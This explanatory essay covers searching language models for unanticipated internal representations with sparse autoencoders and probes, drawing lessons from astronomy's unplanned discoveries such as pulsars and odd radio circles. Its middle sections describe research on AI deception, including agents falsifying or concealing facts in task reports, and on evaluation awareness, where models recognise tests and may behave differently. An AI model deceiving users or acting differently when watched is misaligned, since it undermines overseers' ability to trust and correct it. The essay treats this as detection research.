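# Searching AI models for internal representations nobody anticipated, with lessons from astronomy

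## What it means to search a model for something nobody has named

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Interpretability researchers then study what those numbers have come to do. Much of their work is a search for internal representations, which are patterns in a model's inner workings that track some property of the text or the situation, such as whether a sentence is in French or a speaker is lying.

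Safety researchers usually start with a property they consider dangerous, such as deception, then build and run a detector for it. Another kind of search starts without a named property and tries to find representations nobody anticipated. This kind is much harder to evaluate because no one has a list of what it should have found. Astronomers have long dealt with the same difficulty, because their surveys record far more objects than people can inspect, including some of kinds no one had foreseen.

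### Activations and directions

A model splits text into small pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them. This list is called an activation, and each number in it belongs to one neuron. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) use "concept" in *Position* to mean, roughly, a quality that a text may or may not have and that can be described in ordinary language.

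Reading the list neuron by neuron does not get far, because neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many concepts. Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a set of weights, one for each neuron. Multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding the results shows how far the activation points in that direction. The idea that models store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) connects its popularity with a 2013 finding about the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gave a result close to subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man", as if one gender direction separated both pairs.

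The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a model uses is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and models that arrange the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, that some concepts are directions (film-review sentiment, truthfulness, the latitude of places), but each finding covers one concept in one model and does not carry over to others. A concept can also have more than one direction. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found about 20 separate directions that encode deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

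Neurons probably mix concepts because models appear to need far more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept can't have a neuron to itself. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write an activation as a sum of directions, one for each concept, each multiplied by how strongly the text expresses that concept. When concepts outnumber neurons, these directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

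Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions lie 120 degrees apart. When a text contains one of the three, the reading is 1 along its direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so the concept can be identified. When a text contains all three, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts occur together. According to Garg and colleagues, if at most k out of m concepts are present in any one text, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to read off every concept with a set of weights and a small error. For a fixed k, doubling the neurons roughly squares the number of concepts they can hold. The readings are subject to interference, meaning that the presence of one concept slightly raises or lowers the reading for another.

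### The sparse autoencoder

If directions overlap and nobody has a list of them, researchers have to infer them from the activations alone, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate stage. Older autoencoders make that stage narrow, which forces the network to compress the input. In an SAE the stage can be far wider than the input, but only a few of its units may be active at a time. These units are called latents, though many papers call them features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the design into an encoder, a decoder and a loss function, which is the quantity that training minimizes.

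Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a version that is easy to write down. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each latent i:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of weights and cᵢ a learned constant. Taking the maximum with zero means that a latent is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are on:

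x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, and b is a constant list. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the following quantity, averaged over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The rest is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match, which would push the penalty toward zero without changing the copy.

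The penalty grows with the size of each strength, so training also lowers the strengths of latents that ought to be active, as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the others to zero.

Neither recipe specifies any concepts. Training rewards accurate copying from a few parts, and researchers hope the parts will match concepts, because a single sentence contains only a few of the concepts in a whole library. They often do. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The SAEs had latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security flaws in code.

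The same experiment shows two limits on any search through latents. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they responded to nothing in a sample of 10 million tokens, but that still left nearly 12 million live ones to search. The copies also captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent may have lain outside the dictionary, where a search through latents would miss it.

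### Putting words to latents

A newly trained latent has a number but no name. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out that people cannot label millions of latents by hand, and they built an open-source pipeline that uses language models to label them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure. For each latent, the researcher samples a small set of texts from across its range of activation strengths, gives them to a language model, and asks for a description of about 10 to 20 tokens.

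Researchers then score the description. In one method, a language model uses the description to predict the latent's strength on various texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Peng and colleagues describe another method, in which a model marks which texts contain the stated concept and the researcher checks how well the marks agree with the latent. Paulo and colleagues add a score based on what happens when someone changes the latent's value. This score accounts for some latents that the other methods fail to explain.

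A label describes a latent best when the latent activates strongly. The texts that most strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet were almost all about the bridge, while weaker activations also occurred on texts about other bridges, other monuments and San Francisco landmarks in general.

### Searching with a name and without one

A targeted search looks for a concept that the researcher has named in advance. The standard tool is a probe, a set of weights chosen so that the weighted total separates activations that have the concept from activations that lack it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to make one for deception. They take about 200 short factual statements and feed each to a model twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive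 one. They discard the last five tokens so that the probe cannot just learn whether the statement is true. Then they fit a logistic regression, a standard two-way classifier, to the remaining activations at one layer. Because the statement is worded the same way both times, the probe picks up the difference that the instruction made.

Such a probe can do very well on one kind of lie and badly on another. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. With the default instructions, Natarajan and colleagues got 0.984 on one set of lies and 0.374, worse than guessing, on another. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the second figure to 0.697, though they picked that wording with hindsight. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in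 their performance. The researchers conclude that an organisation should define the threat it cares about and then match a probe to it, which is sound advice if the organisation knows the threat.

Lee and colleagues retell a case that shows how researchers can miss a representation by looking for it in the wrong terms. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and probed it for the position on the board. Probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which might have suggested that the model had no simple representation of the board. But probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent, which showed that the model did represent the board simply, in terms of whose stones they were rather than their colour.

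An open search lists or ranks what is present without the researcher naming a concept first. With an SAE, the researcher runs text through the model, collects the active latents, sorts them by a criterion such as how well each predicts an outcome, and reads the labels of those at the top. Peng and colleagues, who argue that SAEs are better suited to this job than to targeted work, describe the concept as the output of the search rather than its input. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) automate much of the process in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. One AI agent writes sets of prompts, links activations that lie close together, and retrieves candidate latents that are statistically distinct and coherent in meaning. Another agent proposes rival explanations and tests them.

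Such a search is open only to a degree, because someone still chooses the texts, the layer and the criterion. A latent that none of the texts activates will never appear on the list. However researchers find a direction, they can test it by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations, or subtracting one, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### Risks that already have names

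Deception is the most familiar target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the AI system's own objectives and actions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also defines deception functionally. An algorithm deceives if it leads another party to act as though something false were true, while not acting that way itself. Under this definition, a true but selective statement can be deceptive, and we can identify deception without looking inside the system.

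*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) breaks deception down further for AI agents that carry out office and shopping tasks and then report to a user. Falsification is an explicit claim that the record of the task contradicts. Concealment is leaving out an important fact that the agent had already come across, and equivocation is hiding such a fact behind evasive wording. These definitions all describe what a system does, whereas a deception probe measures an internal pattern that its builders hope will accompany the behaviour.

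The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines situational awareness as a system's ability to access and use information about itself, how people can modify it, or the context in which it is running. Evaluation awareness is one form of situational awareness, in which a model recognizes, internally or in its stated output, that it is being tested. This matters because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each.

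A model's internal awareness of being evaluated can differ from the awareness it states. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and the probe's direction was the average difference between their activations. In all six models they studied, this direction separated chat logs from benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, though differences in style between the two may account for part of this. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness in words, and the probe's score for a prompt barely correlated with what the model then wrote.

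According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most leading developers now evaluate new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception and situational awareness. A search that found either today would find something developers already look for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites early work on situational awareness in language models in 2023, a benchmark with a part on recognising evaluations in 2024, and a systematic study of how models tell tests from deployment in 2025. Also in 2024, Claude 3 Opus began to reason unprompted about being tested during an information retrieval task. Anyone who had found an internal representation of "this is a test" a few years earlier would have discovered something that did not yet have a name.

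Whether a representation is "unanticipated" therefore depends on who is searching and when. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown when the researcher could not have specified beforehand that it would answer the question, even if the concept is ordinary. Their example is surprise, which turned out to predict clicks on news headlines. This is a weaker sense of "unknown" than a representation that was on nobody's list, and finding concepts like surprise is only indirect evidence about whether a method can find such representations.

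### How a find can be false

The latent that an open search ranks highest may be an artefact, produced by the method and not by the model. Heidari and colleagues guarded against this when they compared their probe's scores with the models' statements. The probe's highest correlation at any layer of any model was 0.188. Random directions, tested across the same layers, peaked at 0.134 in that model, and in four of the six models they peaked higher than the probe. Reported alone, the probe's peaks would mostly have shown the effect of trying many layers.

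Other finds are real but uninteresting. Peng and colleagues list labels that came from a general body of text, including "Byzantine Empire", "Rabbit" and "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia", all of which a language model would be expected to represent. Alarming labels can be just as unsurprising. A model trained on crime novels, for example, would almost certainly need to represent lying. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying, deception and the pursuit of power in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies differs from being able to lie and from actually lying.

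The remaining failure is the most misleading, because the latent is real and may well matter, but its description is wrong. In a simple example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), an existing label described a latent as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Sometimes a label names the right concept but overstates how broadly the latent responds to it. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used translations to test latents whose labels described a meaning. The latents failed to respond to the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. If a latent labelled "deception" behaved like that, an auditor who relied on it would overlook deception in Serbian, and the label would not indicate this gap.

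A label can also accurately describe the texts that activate a latent but mislead readers about what the latent does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports on a latent that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it activated on texts in which a chatbot denies having thoughts or emotions. When the experimenters turned it up strongly and asked the model whether it was sentient, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At that setting, only 12 of 96 answers were free of obvious repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so some of the odd behaviour may be an artefact of steering the model too strongly.

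### Counting false alarms

A search can also fail because false positives far outnumber the latents that matter. Suppose an SAE has 1,000,000 latents and 20 of them matter. A test with 90 per cent recall finds 18 of the 20. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it adds about 10,000 false positives, so fewer than 0.2 per cent of the flagged latents matter. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 835 hours.

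The test's false-positive rate, the share of uninteresting items it wrongly flags, is 1 per cent. Its false-discovery share, the share of flagged items that turn out to be wrong or uninteresting, is 99.8 per cent. The two figures differ so much because very few latents matter. If 20,000 latents mattered instead of 20, the same test would produce 18,000 good flags and 9,800 bad ones, so nearly two thirds of the flags would be good. With only 20 to find, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 1 in 55,600 for even half the flags to be good.

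Detectors with excellent overall scores can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts of one model's work through a second, open-weight model and trained probes on the second model's activations. Their probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979. When they set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless turns, it caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained falsification (18.9 per cent). At a 2 per cent false-alarm rate it caught 56.8 per cent of those runs, and at 5 per cent it caught them all.

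That false-alarm rate is per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a threshold set at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 15 per cent of honest runs at least once. Among 10,000 runs, 100 of which contained a falsification, the probe would then flag roughly 19 of those 100 and 1,470 of the 9,900 honest runs.

With a named target, researchers can estimate the share of false discoveries beforehand if they guess how common the behaviour is. In an open search, nobody knows whether 20 latents matter, or 20,000, or none, so researchers can learn that share only by following up the flagged items one by one and counting the false ones. This is slow work, and astronomers have done a good deal of it.

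## How astronomers came upon kinds of object they had not predicted

### The discovery of pulsars

Astronomers discovered pulsars while looking for something else. A pulsar is a spinning neutron star, a very dense object about 10 miles across, that sends out a beam of radio waves. A telescope on Earth receives a pulse each time the beam sweeps past. Theorists had predicted neutron stars in the 1930s, but the discovery of pulsars in 1967 was an accident, according to *The 59th Karl Jansky Lecture* (Kellermann, 2025).

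Antony Hewish of Cambridge designed a telescope to find quasars, which are very bright, distant objects that look like stars. The radio signal from such a compact source flickers as it crosses the solar wind, the gas streaming out from the Sun, so the telescope had to follow rapid changes in signal strength. Jocelyn Bell (later Bell Burnell), a PhD student, helped to build it, ran it and read its output. *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (Bell Burnell, 1979) reports that pens drew 96 feet of chart a day and that a full scan of the sky took four days. The team did not use a computer at first, because they did not yet know how the telescope behaved and because people can spot differences between signals that are hard to program a computer to spot.

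After six to eight weeks, Bell noticed some "scruff" that didn't look quite like a flickering source or man-made interference. She remembered seeing it before, from the same patch of sky. According to her lecture slides, it took up about a quarter of an inch in the 400 feet of chart from one scan, or roughly one part in 19,000.

Bell began making faster recordings when the source passed overhead. For weeks she recorded only noise. At the end of November the scruff came back, and the fast chart showed pulses 1⅓ seconds apart. Hewish first thought they must be man-made. But the source returned every 23 hours 56 minutes, in step with the stars, whereas most human activity follows a 24-hour day. The group also considered and ruled out radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits, and a large metal building beside the telescope. Two colleagues then picked up the pulses with a different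 telescope and receiver, which ruled out an equipment fault. Another colleague measured the signal's dispersion, the delay of low frequencies behind high ones that builds up as radio waves cross the thin gas between the stars. This measurement placed the source outside the solar system but inside our galaxy.

The pulses were so regular that the group briefly considered whether another civilisation was sending them. A transmitter on a planet circling its own sun would have shown a changing Doppler shift, but Hewish's timings showed only the shift caused by the Earth's motion. Just before Christmas, Bell found a second source in a different part of the sky, with pulses 1.2 seconds apart, and two more followed within weeks. Four sources were much harder to explain away than one. Bell also checked miles of old chart for sources she had missed, and found some faint candidates but nothing as definite.

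Norris (2016), in *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data*, identifies seven conditions behind Jocelyn Bell's discovery of pulsars. Bell was observing the radio sky at a higher time resolution than anyone had before. She knew the instrument well enough to tell interference from signal. She examined all the data by eye, was observant enough to recognise something unexpected, and had an open mind. She worked among people who were used to making discoveries, and she was persistent.

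Norris was then planning the Evolutionary Map of the Universe (EMU), a radio survey that he expected to detect about 70 million galaxies. He thought the survey would have difficulty meeting three of the seven conditions. The telescope was so complex that probably nobody would know it well enough, nobody could look at all the data, and no tool existed that could recognise the unexpected for them. Anyone searching millions of latents in a language model faces much the same problems.

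A list of conditions drawn from one success may include some that did not matter. Kellermann describes how Charles Schisler, who ran a US military radar station in Alaska in 1967, noticed that he seemed to be receiving echoes when he was not transmitting. He traced them to the direction of the Crab Nebula and went on to locate several other pulsars, but the work stayed secret for 40 years. Schisler too knew his instrument well, but he worked at a missile-warning station, where people were not used to astronomical discovery. Working among people who are used to it may therefore matter more for publishing a find than for making one.

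Bell stressed the importance of reading the data by eye. In her thesis, which Kellermann quotes, she wrote that if the signal had gone straight into a computer, the group might well have missed pulsars, because "the computer would not have been programmed to search for unexpected objects".

### Counting the unplanned discoveries

Pulsars were one unexpected discovery, and several astronomers have tried to estimate how common such discoveries are. Norris reports that the radio astronomer Ron Ekers examined 17 major astronomical discoveries from the previous 60 years. Seven came from observations designed to test a hypothesis or to study a known type of object, and ten were unexpected.

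These numbers are rough. The plot in *Big and Small* (Ekers, 2010) covers only radio astronomy. It draws on a table in *The Exploration of the Unknown* (Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues), which counts 11 of the 17 discoveries, not ten, as owing nothing directly to theory. *Discovery of Odd Radio Circles and Other Peculiars in the First Year* (Gupta, Norris and colleagues, 2025) cites Ekers but gives seven planned discoveries out of 18. The unplanned share is between 59 and 65 per cent in every version, but it includes different kinds of discovery. Among the 11 are the spin rates of Mercury and Venus, which are new facts about familiar planets, and the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, which theorists had predicted but which its discoverers found independently of that prediction.

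Norris also compared the key projects in the Hubble Space Telescope's funding proposal with the telescope's ten greatest discoveries, as chosen by National Geographic in 2005. Only one of the ten, a better measurement of how fast the universe is expanding, was a key project. Individual scientists had planned four more. The other five were unplanned, including dark energy, the only one to win a Nobel Prize. Norris warns that surveys could miss "the 90% of discoveries that are unexpected", but four of the nine discoveries outside the key projects were planned, so the share in his own table is 50 per cent.

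He admits that the top ten is subjective, and the choice of list can change the conclusion. Kellermann's plot of discoveries in radio astronomy levels off, with only a few in the past 40 years. *The SKA and the Unknown Unknowns* (Wilkinson, 2015) uses a personal list that shows a much gentler decline, from 14 discoveries in the 1960s and 1970s to 12 in the 1990s and 2000s.

Still, the counts are fair evidence that an instrument's stated goals are a poor guide to what people will find with it. They do not show that a dedicated search for the unexpected works better than a targeted one. Bell was working on a quasar survey, and Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who discovered the microwave background, were trying to get rid of noise in a receiver. In both cases, people doing planned work followed up a signal they could not explain.

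### New objects, new patterns and discarded data

Norris divides unexpected discoveries into new types of object, such as pulsars and quasars, and new phenomena, which appear as odd patterns in the properties of known objects. (In a language model, the counterparts might be an unfamiliar latent and an unfamiliar combination of familiar latents.) Dark energy was a new phenomenon. The supernovae that revealed it were a known type of object, but their brightness did not vary as predicted with their redshift, the stretching of their light by the expansion of the universe. A search that scored each supernova separately for strangeness could have missed this pattern.

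To find such patterns, Norris proposes starting with a simulated universe that contains everything astronomers think they know. The researcher calculates what the telescope would record of that universe, given its limited sensitivity and coverage, and compares the result with the real data across every combination of measured quantities. Any significant difference means an error in the data or the simulation, or a discovery. The method requires a theory good enough to base a simulation on.

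Unexpected discovery also depends on keeping the data. ASKAP, the Australian telescope that EMU uses, was due to produce about 70 petabytes of time-series data a year, which software would reduce to about 4 petabytes of images. Storing all the original data would cost too much. The images are enough for the survey's stated goals, but Norris warns that the information lost in making them may be essential to an unexpected discovery.

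The vast majority of objects that EMU detects are less than one arcminute across, about a thirtieth of the width of the Moon. Norris also pointed out that EMU would never detect anything larger if astronomers threw away the data from the most closely spaced pairs of antennas, which capture larger structures, as they might be tempted to do. Three years later, his colleagues found rings about 80 arcseconds (1.3 arcminutes) across in the pilot survey.

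### Odd radio circles and Hanny's Voorwerp

Anna Kapinska, a member of the EMU team, noticed the first ring while browsing the new images in 2019. It was a faint circle of radio emission that fitted no known type of object. Norris recalls in *‘WTF?’* that Emil Lenc found another a few days later, and that the team then searched the rest of the data by eye. Norris had expected machine learning to make such discoveries because the volume of data was so large.

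*Unexpected Circular Radio Objects at High Galactic Latitude* (Norris, Intema and colleagues, 2020) describes rings that the team at first suspected were an imaging artefact. They ruled this out by observing the rings with a second telescope and finding them in earlier data from a third. They also found a similar ring in 2013 observations from a telescope in India. They named the objects odd radio circles.

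Algorithms began finding odd radio circles only after people had discovered the class by eye. Gupta and colleagues recount that a machine-learning search in 2022 recovered the first circle from the pilot survey and found another that people had missed when they searched all the images by eye. For the first year of the main survey, with about 3 million detected sources, they used a detector trained on 5,000 radio galaxies, of which about 100 were rare or peculiar, including odd radio circles. The researchers inspected all 1,794 sources that the detector flagged above the chosen confidence threshold. They found five new circles, or one for every 359 sources inspected, along with two candidates and 55 galaxies surrounded by other diffuse emission. This was largely a targeted search, because the detector had learned from known circles.

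*Deep polarimetry study reveals double ring ORC-like structures* (2025) notes that astronomers no longer count two of the original four objects as genuine odd radio circles, and associates those two with an active galaxy that has two lobes of radio emission. *Single- and double-headed odd radio circles in the LOFAR surveys* (2026) lists 18 sources with the right structure, nine of them only candidates, and describes the population as rare, varied and of unclear origin. *A Population Synthesis Model for Odd Radio Circles Produced by Shock-Bubble Interactions* (2026) offers one explanation, but mentions that a rival model, in which the circles are bubbles seen end-on, also reproduces the observed numbers. Astronomers are confident that odd radio circles exist, but seven years after Kapinska's find they have not settled what the circles are.

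Volunteers have made similar finds by eye. Galaxy Zoo is a website where members of the public classify galaxies from pictures. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch school teacher, was classifying a spiral galaxy there when she noticed a green blob beside it. *Proceedings of the 2011 New York Workshop on Computer, Earth and Space* (2011) describes the blob, now called Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object"), as a cloud of glowing gas. The gas probably glows because of light from a quasar that shone at the galaxy's centre about 100,000 years ago and has since died.

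Other volunteers had seen the blob before van Arkel, but according to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), she was the first to ask about it. The site's questions were about the shapes of galaxies, such as whether one had a central bulge, and the earliest record of the discovery is in the project's discussion forum. *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014) reports that the discovery inspired a systematic search of other galaxies, which found more than 40 similar clouds. The discovery required someone to decide that the blob was worth asking about, and a place to ask, as well as people to look at all the data.

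### Fast radio bursts and microwave ovens

In 2007 astronomers reported the first fast radio burst, a pulse of radio waves lasting a few milliseconds. They found it in data the Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded several years earlier, so the discovery was possible only because someone had kept the data. The burst's low frequencies arrived later than its high ones, as a pulsar's do, and it seemed to come from far outside our galaxy.

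In 2011, another group reported signals detected at Parkes that showed a similar lag but probably came from the ground. The Parkes receiver has 13 beams, which point at slightly different patches of sky, and these signals, called perytons, appeared in all or most of them at once. A distant source would appear in only a few. Astronomers express the lag as a number called the dispersion measure, and for many perytons it was around 400, close to the first burst's 375. Since a source on the ground could apparently produce such a similar lag, the first burst might have come from the ground too.

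Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) identified the cause in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*. The observatory had installed a monitor for radio interference in December 2014, and three perytons occurred the following month. Each coincided with emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, a band in which microwave ovens emit. A telescope in India was observing the same part of the sky during one of them and did not detect it.

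The team then heated mugs of water in the site's ovens. The first session produced one peryton, possibly from a different oven that someone else was using, and the second produced none. On 17 March 2015 they tried opening an oven door before the cycle had finished. This produced three perytons, each exactly when the door opened. Further tests produced perytons about half the time.

The team also compared the two groups of signals:

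| | Perytons | Fast radio bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Beams | All or most of the 13 | Few, as from a single point in the sky |
| Time of day | Mostly office hours, with a peak around lunch | No pattern |
| Dispersion measure | Clusters near 200 and 400 | No clear clusters |
| Fit to the lag expected from gas in space | Approximate | Precise |

The first burst needed a separate check because its dispersion measure matched that of perytons from the staff kitchen. The telescope was pointing almost due south, so its dish blocked the path from the kitchen oven to the receiver. The oven in the visitors' centre had a clear path to the receiver, but its perytons had dispersion measures near 200, and the burst arrived at 5:50 a.m., when the centre was closed. Petroff and colleagues concluded that the burst was very probably real.

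The lag could not distinguish the two kinds of signal because both had it. Once the team knew how an oven produced a peryton, they could rule out every oven on the site as the source of this burst. Norris recommends that automatic data checks include a related test of whether a strong signal came from nearby or far away. A rule that deleted every strong signal as interference could also delete real bursts.

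### Discoveries that people missed

All these histories end in a discovery, so they cannot show how often a similar search finds nothing. Bell Burnell does not say how many other odd marks turned out to be interference. Ekers calls instrumental errors the most common cause of an unusual result, but gives no figure.

Kellermann describes several missed discoveries that are known because somebody else made them later. Astronomers had photographed quasars as early as 1880 and taken them for ordinary stars. Two years before quasars became a recognised class, John Bolton suggested that one of them might be a distant object with a large redshift, which would explain its puzzling spectrum. Jesse Greenstein, an expert on such spectra, rejected the idea and later told Kellermann that he had been afraid to take the risk. Several scientists detected the microwave background before Penzias and Wilson,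 but ignored it, blamed their instruments or did not see its importance. Russell Hulse nearly missed the first known pulsar in orbit around another neutron star, because its signal was only 3 per cent above his cutoff on the day he found it.

The astronomer Martin Harwit tried to estimate how many phenomena astronomers had yet to discover. One of his methods, as Wilkinson and colleagues summarise it, was to look at how often instruments of quite different kinds had independently found the same phenomenon. If they keep finding the same ones, few probably remain to be found. Harwit concluded that astronomers had seen perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the major phenomena they will ever observe. Wilkinson and colleagues say that one may doubt the precise figure. The method will also overestimate the share already found if different instruments tend to miss the same things.

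To calculate a useful success rate for a search, astronomers need a record of everything it flagged, including the candidates that led to no discovery. Case histories rarely contain such a record, but astronomers can keep one when an algorithm ranks all the objects in a survey by how unusual they are and people check the highest-ranked ones.

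## How often outlier searches of the sky find something new

In the searches described here, software did much of the work that Jocelyn Bell did by eye. The searches found hundreds of objects that nobody had reported before. Most belonged to known classes, and no team reported a new class.

### From light curve to follow-up

The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) is a wide-angle camera on a 48-inch telescope in California that repeatedly photographs the northern sky. Its images provide a light curve, or record of brightness over time, for each object. In *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3*, Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues (2020) used a typical procedure to search the survey's third data release for unusual light curves.

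They first reduced each light curve to 42 measurements. Some describe the brightness, such as its range and its scatter around the average. Others describe how strongly the brightness pattern repeats, and over what period. The team rescaled each measurement to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that the choice of units would not affect the results. The algorithms use only these 42 numbers, so an object that is strange in some other way will get an ordinary score.

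Each algorithm then computed an outlier score for every object, and the team took the top 40 from each ranking. An expert examined them all in a purpose-built web viewer that shows the original images, the light curves in other colours and any existing catalogue entries.

The team also made new observations of a few objects. They took two spectra of one, a star in the direction of the Andromeda galaxy, about 12 weeks apart. Its speed along the line of sight had changed by 46 kilometres per second, which suggested an unseen companion. They concluded that it was an RS Canum Venaticorum system, a close pair of stars whose brightness varies because of dark spots. An automatic classifier had already given the star that label, so the follow-up confirmed a known candidate.

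### How the scores work

An isolation forest scores objects by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest. Suppose five stars vary in brightness by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 per cent. The algorithm picks a random value between the lowest and the highest and splits the group there. It then splits each part the same way until every star is alone.

The range from 1 to 20 is 19 units wide, and 16 of those units lie between 4 and 20. The first cut therefore has a 16/19, or 84 per cent, chance of isolating the 20 per cent star. No single cut can isolate the 3 per cent star, because it has neighbours on both sides. On average, the 20 per cent star needs 1.2 cuts and the 3 per cent star needs 3.4.

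One complete set of cuts is a tree, and a forest is a collection of trees. When objects have several measurements, the algorithm also picks at random which measurement to cut. Malanchev and colleagues used 1,000 trees, each built from a random sample of 1,000 objects. The fewer cuts it takes on average to isolate an object, the higher its score. The method suits large surveys because it does not calculate the distance between every pair of objects.

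The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data is around an object with how densely packed it is around the object's neighbours. Malanchev and colleagues used each object's 100 nearest neighbours and calculated distances from all 42 measurements. This score can pick out an object just outside a tight cluster, even if other objects are much more isolated. The method was too slow for the largest part of their data.

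They also used two other algorithms. A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as overlapping clouds, ten in this case, and flags objects that are improbable under all of them. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the data and flags objects outside it.

Another common outlier score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder trained on a whole survey learns to reproduce common kinds of object well but often reproduces rare ones badly, so a large error can indicate an outlier. The loss function of a sparse autoencoder includes the same quantity.

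These scores all measure how rare an object's measured values are, and a satellite crossing the image can make a star's values very rare.

### What 277 outliers turned out to be

Malanchev and colleagues searched three areas of sky separately, because the survey had observed them at different intervals. The algorithms' top-40 lists often included the same objects, so together they contained 277 different outliers.

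| Area | Objects | Outliers checked | Artefacts | Already reported | Uncatalogued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda galaxy | 57,546 | 101 | 80 | 14 | 7 |
| Away from the Milky Way's disc | 406,611 | 113 | 95 | 10 | 8 |
| In the Milky Way's disc | 1,790,565 | 63 | 13 | 42 | 8 |
| Total | 2,254,722 | 277 | 188 | 66 | 23 |

Artefacts made up 68 per cent of the outliers, objects already on record 24 per cent, and uncatalogued objects 8 per cent. If only an uncatalogued object counts as a success, the false-discovery share was 92 per cent. The share of artefacts ranged from 84 per cent away from the disc to 21 per cent in it. This may be partly because the team required at least 500 observations per light curve in the disc and only 100 elsewhere. The disc also contains many stars that really do vary, and 28 of the 63 outliers there were Mira variables, a well-known type of pulsating giant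 star.

ZTF's own software had already tried to remove false detections, but these artefacts got through. Many came from satellite trails, cosmic rays or faulty columns in the detector. Others took more work to explain, such as four neighbouring objects that brightened and dimmed in step. One was a known Mira variable, and light from its halo had contaminated the measurements of the other three. Another outlier was a faint star that seemed to flare when the asteroid Barcelona passed in front of it. In a third case, the telescope had sometimes been slightly out of focus, which blurred two close stars together and made one of them appear brighter.

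After the expert had labelled everything, the team looked for a simple rule that would have saved some of this work. In the Andromeda area, two of the 42 measurements separated artefacts from real objects well. Artefacts tended to fit a constant brightness very badly and show little sign of a regular period. The team suggested that a similar rule could filter live alerts from future telescopes. However, it could also discard real one-off explosions, which change in brightness without repeating.

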